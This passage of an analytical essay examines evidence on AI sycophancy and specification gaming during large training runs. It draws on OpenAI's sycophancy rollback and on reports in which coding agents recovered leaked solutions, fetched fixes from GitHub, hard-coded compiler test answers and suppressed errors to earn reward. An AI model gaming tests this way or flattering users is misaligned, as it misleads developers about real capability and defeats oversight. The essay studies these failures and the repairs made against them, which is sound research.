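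| Memory only | 10% | 12% | 38% |
| Fresher data only | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| All except feedback reward | 10% | 17% | 38% |
| All except memory | 40% | 20% | 38% |
| All except fresher data | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| All three (full update) | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The rollback compares only the first and last rows, which are the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, OpenAI would need to train models with each change alone and with each change left out. With three changes, these six models and the two released ones cover every combination. The real update contained more than three changes. With five, the same approach would take 12 models, while covering every combination would take 32. OpenAI would also need to repeat each run to measure chance variation.

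OpenAI reports that each change looked beneficial on its own and suggests that the combination caused the rise in sycophancy. This account fits the first column almost as well as the middle one. Without a test for sycophancy, a feedback reward could have looked beneficial even if it caused the whole rise by itself, especially if users liked the result.

OpenAI's account reports no sycophancy results for single changes and no runs with one change left out. Since the company normally tests changes separately, it may already have had some of the necessary models. If it kept them, it could have tested them for sycophancy without training new ones.

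Memory's effect on sycophancy would be easier to study, because researchers could ask the updated model the same questions with and without a user's stored memories. This would show whether the memories matter, but not whether training had made the model respond to them more strongly. OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

### Cleaning environments during large training runs

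Developers face the same problem of bundled changes with specification gaming. Three technical reports from 2026 describe repairs to environments in which coding agents could find the answer instead of working it out.

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of task. In one environment, CodeWorld, the model must build a software feature from a written specification. In an early run, the model recovered existing implementations from places such as build folders and package caches in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.84% of those that earned reward. If every attempt that recovered an implementation earned reward, then about 29% of all attempts earned reward, and only about 16% did so without recovering one.

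The team removed the revealing repository history, build files, installed copies and duplicate source folders. It also protected the test files against tampering. Zhang and colleagues give no rate of gaming after these repairs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

*MiMo-V2.6* has the opposite gap. It describes a tendency to game in early experiments without giving a rate, and then reports that confirmed gaming stayed below 2% throughout the final runs of both models, the larger of which has about a trillion parameters. By then the team had made at least five changes:

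- During mid-training, it added examples in which the model recognises its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues from the task description. The team says that these improved alignment but gives no figures.
- It deleted leftover solutions and later repository history from the coding environments.
- It blocked network access to published fixes.
- It told the model not to retrieve existing solutions.
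- During reinforcement learning, a grading agent set the reward of confirmed gaming to zero.

The team's search agent eventually found no exploits, though another agent might have found more. Its before-and-after results measure changes in the environments, but not the tendency of the model in training to exploit them.

Each update used about 25,000 attempts, so if the figure of just under 2% refers to all of them, it still means about 500 gamed attempts per update. The grader confirmed gaming only when it found evidence that a solution depended on an external or leaked answer, so the figure leaves out other ways of satisfying weak tests. The grader's verdicts also determined the reward, so training could have favoured undetected gaming.

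The MiMo team ran one relevant comparison, training the smaller model on code with and without the grading agent, which compared several attempts at the same task and rewarded the better solutions more. Separate audits found that models trained without this grading increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. This is better evidence that grading affected the model's behaviour than the 2% figure is. However, the team doesn't report how often the models did these things. The grader also penalised leaked answers as well as rewarding good code, so the comparison can't separate those two effects.

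### When a repair moves the problem

While training *Avalon-M1*, a model with 120 billion parameters, its developers checked the 147 environments every one to three days. In 60 of them, some form of the reference answer had leaked to the model, often through error messages or feedback. The developers made 305 fixes, which covered these leaks as well as crashes and faulty grading.

One audit examined a training run in which developers closed an exploit midway by removing later repository history from a set of repair tasks called OpenSWE. After the change, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project's code or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions received an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others, and accounted for about 87% of the total reward.

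This displacement is hard to explain if the model used the repository history only because it was available. But, as with the agents Gui studied, it doesn't show where the habit came from, because the team did not train a comparison model with both routes closed from the start.

A different repair has a clearer before-and-after result. In a task to write a C compiler, one agent used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the known test programs, then stored them in a table. Its solution scored 1,247 points, while the best honest one scored 289. The environment already changed variable names and spacing to catch such tables, but this one still matched all 518 altered programs. When the team also rewrote constants and added redundant code, the table failed on 98.6% of programs. The repair disabled that table, but this result doesn't show whether the model then looked for another shortcut.

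| Report | Gaming before repairs | Gaming after repairs | Where measured | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Seen in early experiments, no rate | Confirmed cases below 2% | Final training runs | Training examples, instructions, network access and rewards |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12.33% of attempts in one early run | No rate | CodeWorld | Several leaks closed together, test files protected |
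| *Avalon-M1* | Figures for some environments, no overall rate | 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions used the network after the history fix | Selected environments among 147 | Sandbox, agent software and the model itself, which was still training |

### What production cases add to laboratory studies

These reports show that gaming can occur without researchers planting an exploit. Most of the laboratory experiments let a model rewrite its own tests or gave it a similarly obvious opening. The Avalon team found subtler exploits, including a supposed Rust program that only started a Python server. In another environment, a graphics driver that rejected every input could earn most of the points that the best solutions earned, because failure was the correct result in 93% of the visible test cases.

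Production models are also much larger than the models used in most of the controlled experiments on gaming, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may find exploits that small ones can't, and long runs give them more chances to do so. Laboratory experiments with planted exploits may therefore underestimate how often a model finds another exploit after one is closed.

Developers also choose what to disclose and have an interest in showing that their repairs worked. Their admissions of failure, such as OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers or Avalon's displaced exploit, are more credible than an unquantified claim of improvement. Outside checks can help. The Avalon team found that 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from MiMo still had the solution on another branch of the repository. The team doesn't say which release the tasks came from, so its finding doesn't directly contradict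 the MiMo team's claim that its search agent eventually found nothing.

Better evidence is expensive to get. Reinforcement learning cost about $2.6 million for the larger MiMo model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. But a useful comparison doesn't have to repeat a whole run. Zhang and colleagues fixed an overly lenient grader and restarted from saved checkpoints. The grader had given full reward to an attempt with 90 rejected tool calls, and malformed calls later spread until reward collapsed.

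| Restarted from step | Added repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Penalty of 0.1 per format error | Performance deteriorated again at step 146 |
| 130 | Shorter responses and fewer turns | Reward collapsed again at step 187 |
| 170 | Zero reward and an immediate stop after the first malformed call | Training remained stable through step 270 |

The last restart is close to a controlled comparison. From step 170, training without the final repair collapsed within 17 steps, while training with it remained stable for 100 steps. However, there was only one run of each kind, and the team also redistributed computing resources among the tasks, apparently at about the same point. Developers could use the same design to study specification gaming. They would continue training two copies of a checkpoint for a few dozen steps, one with a known leak and one without, then test both in an unfamiliar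 environment and discard the copy trained with the leak.
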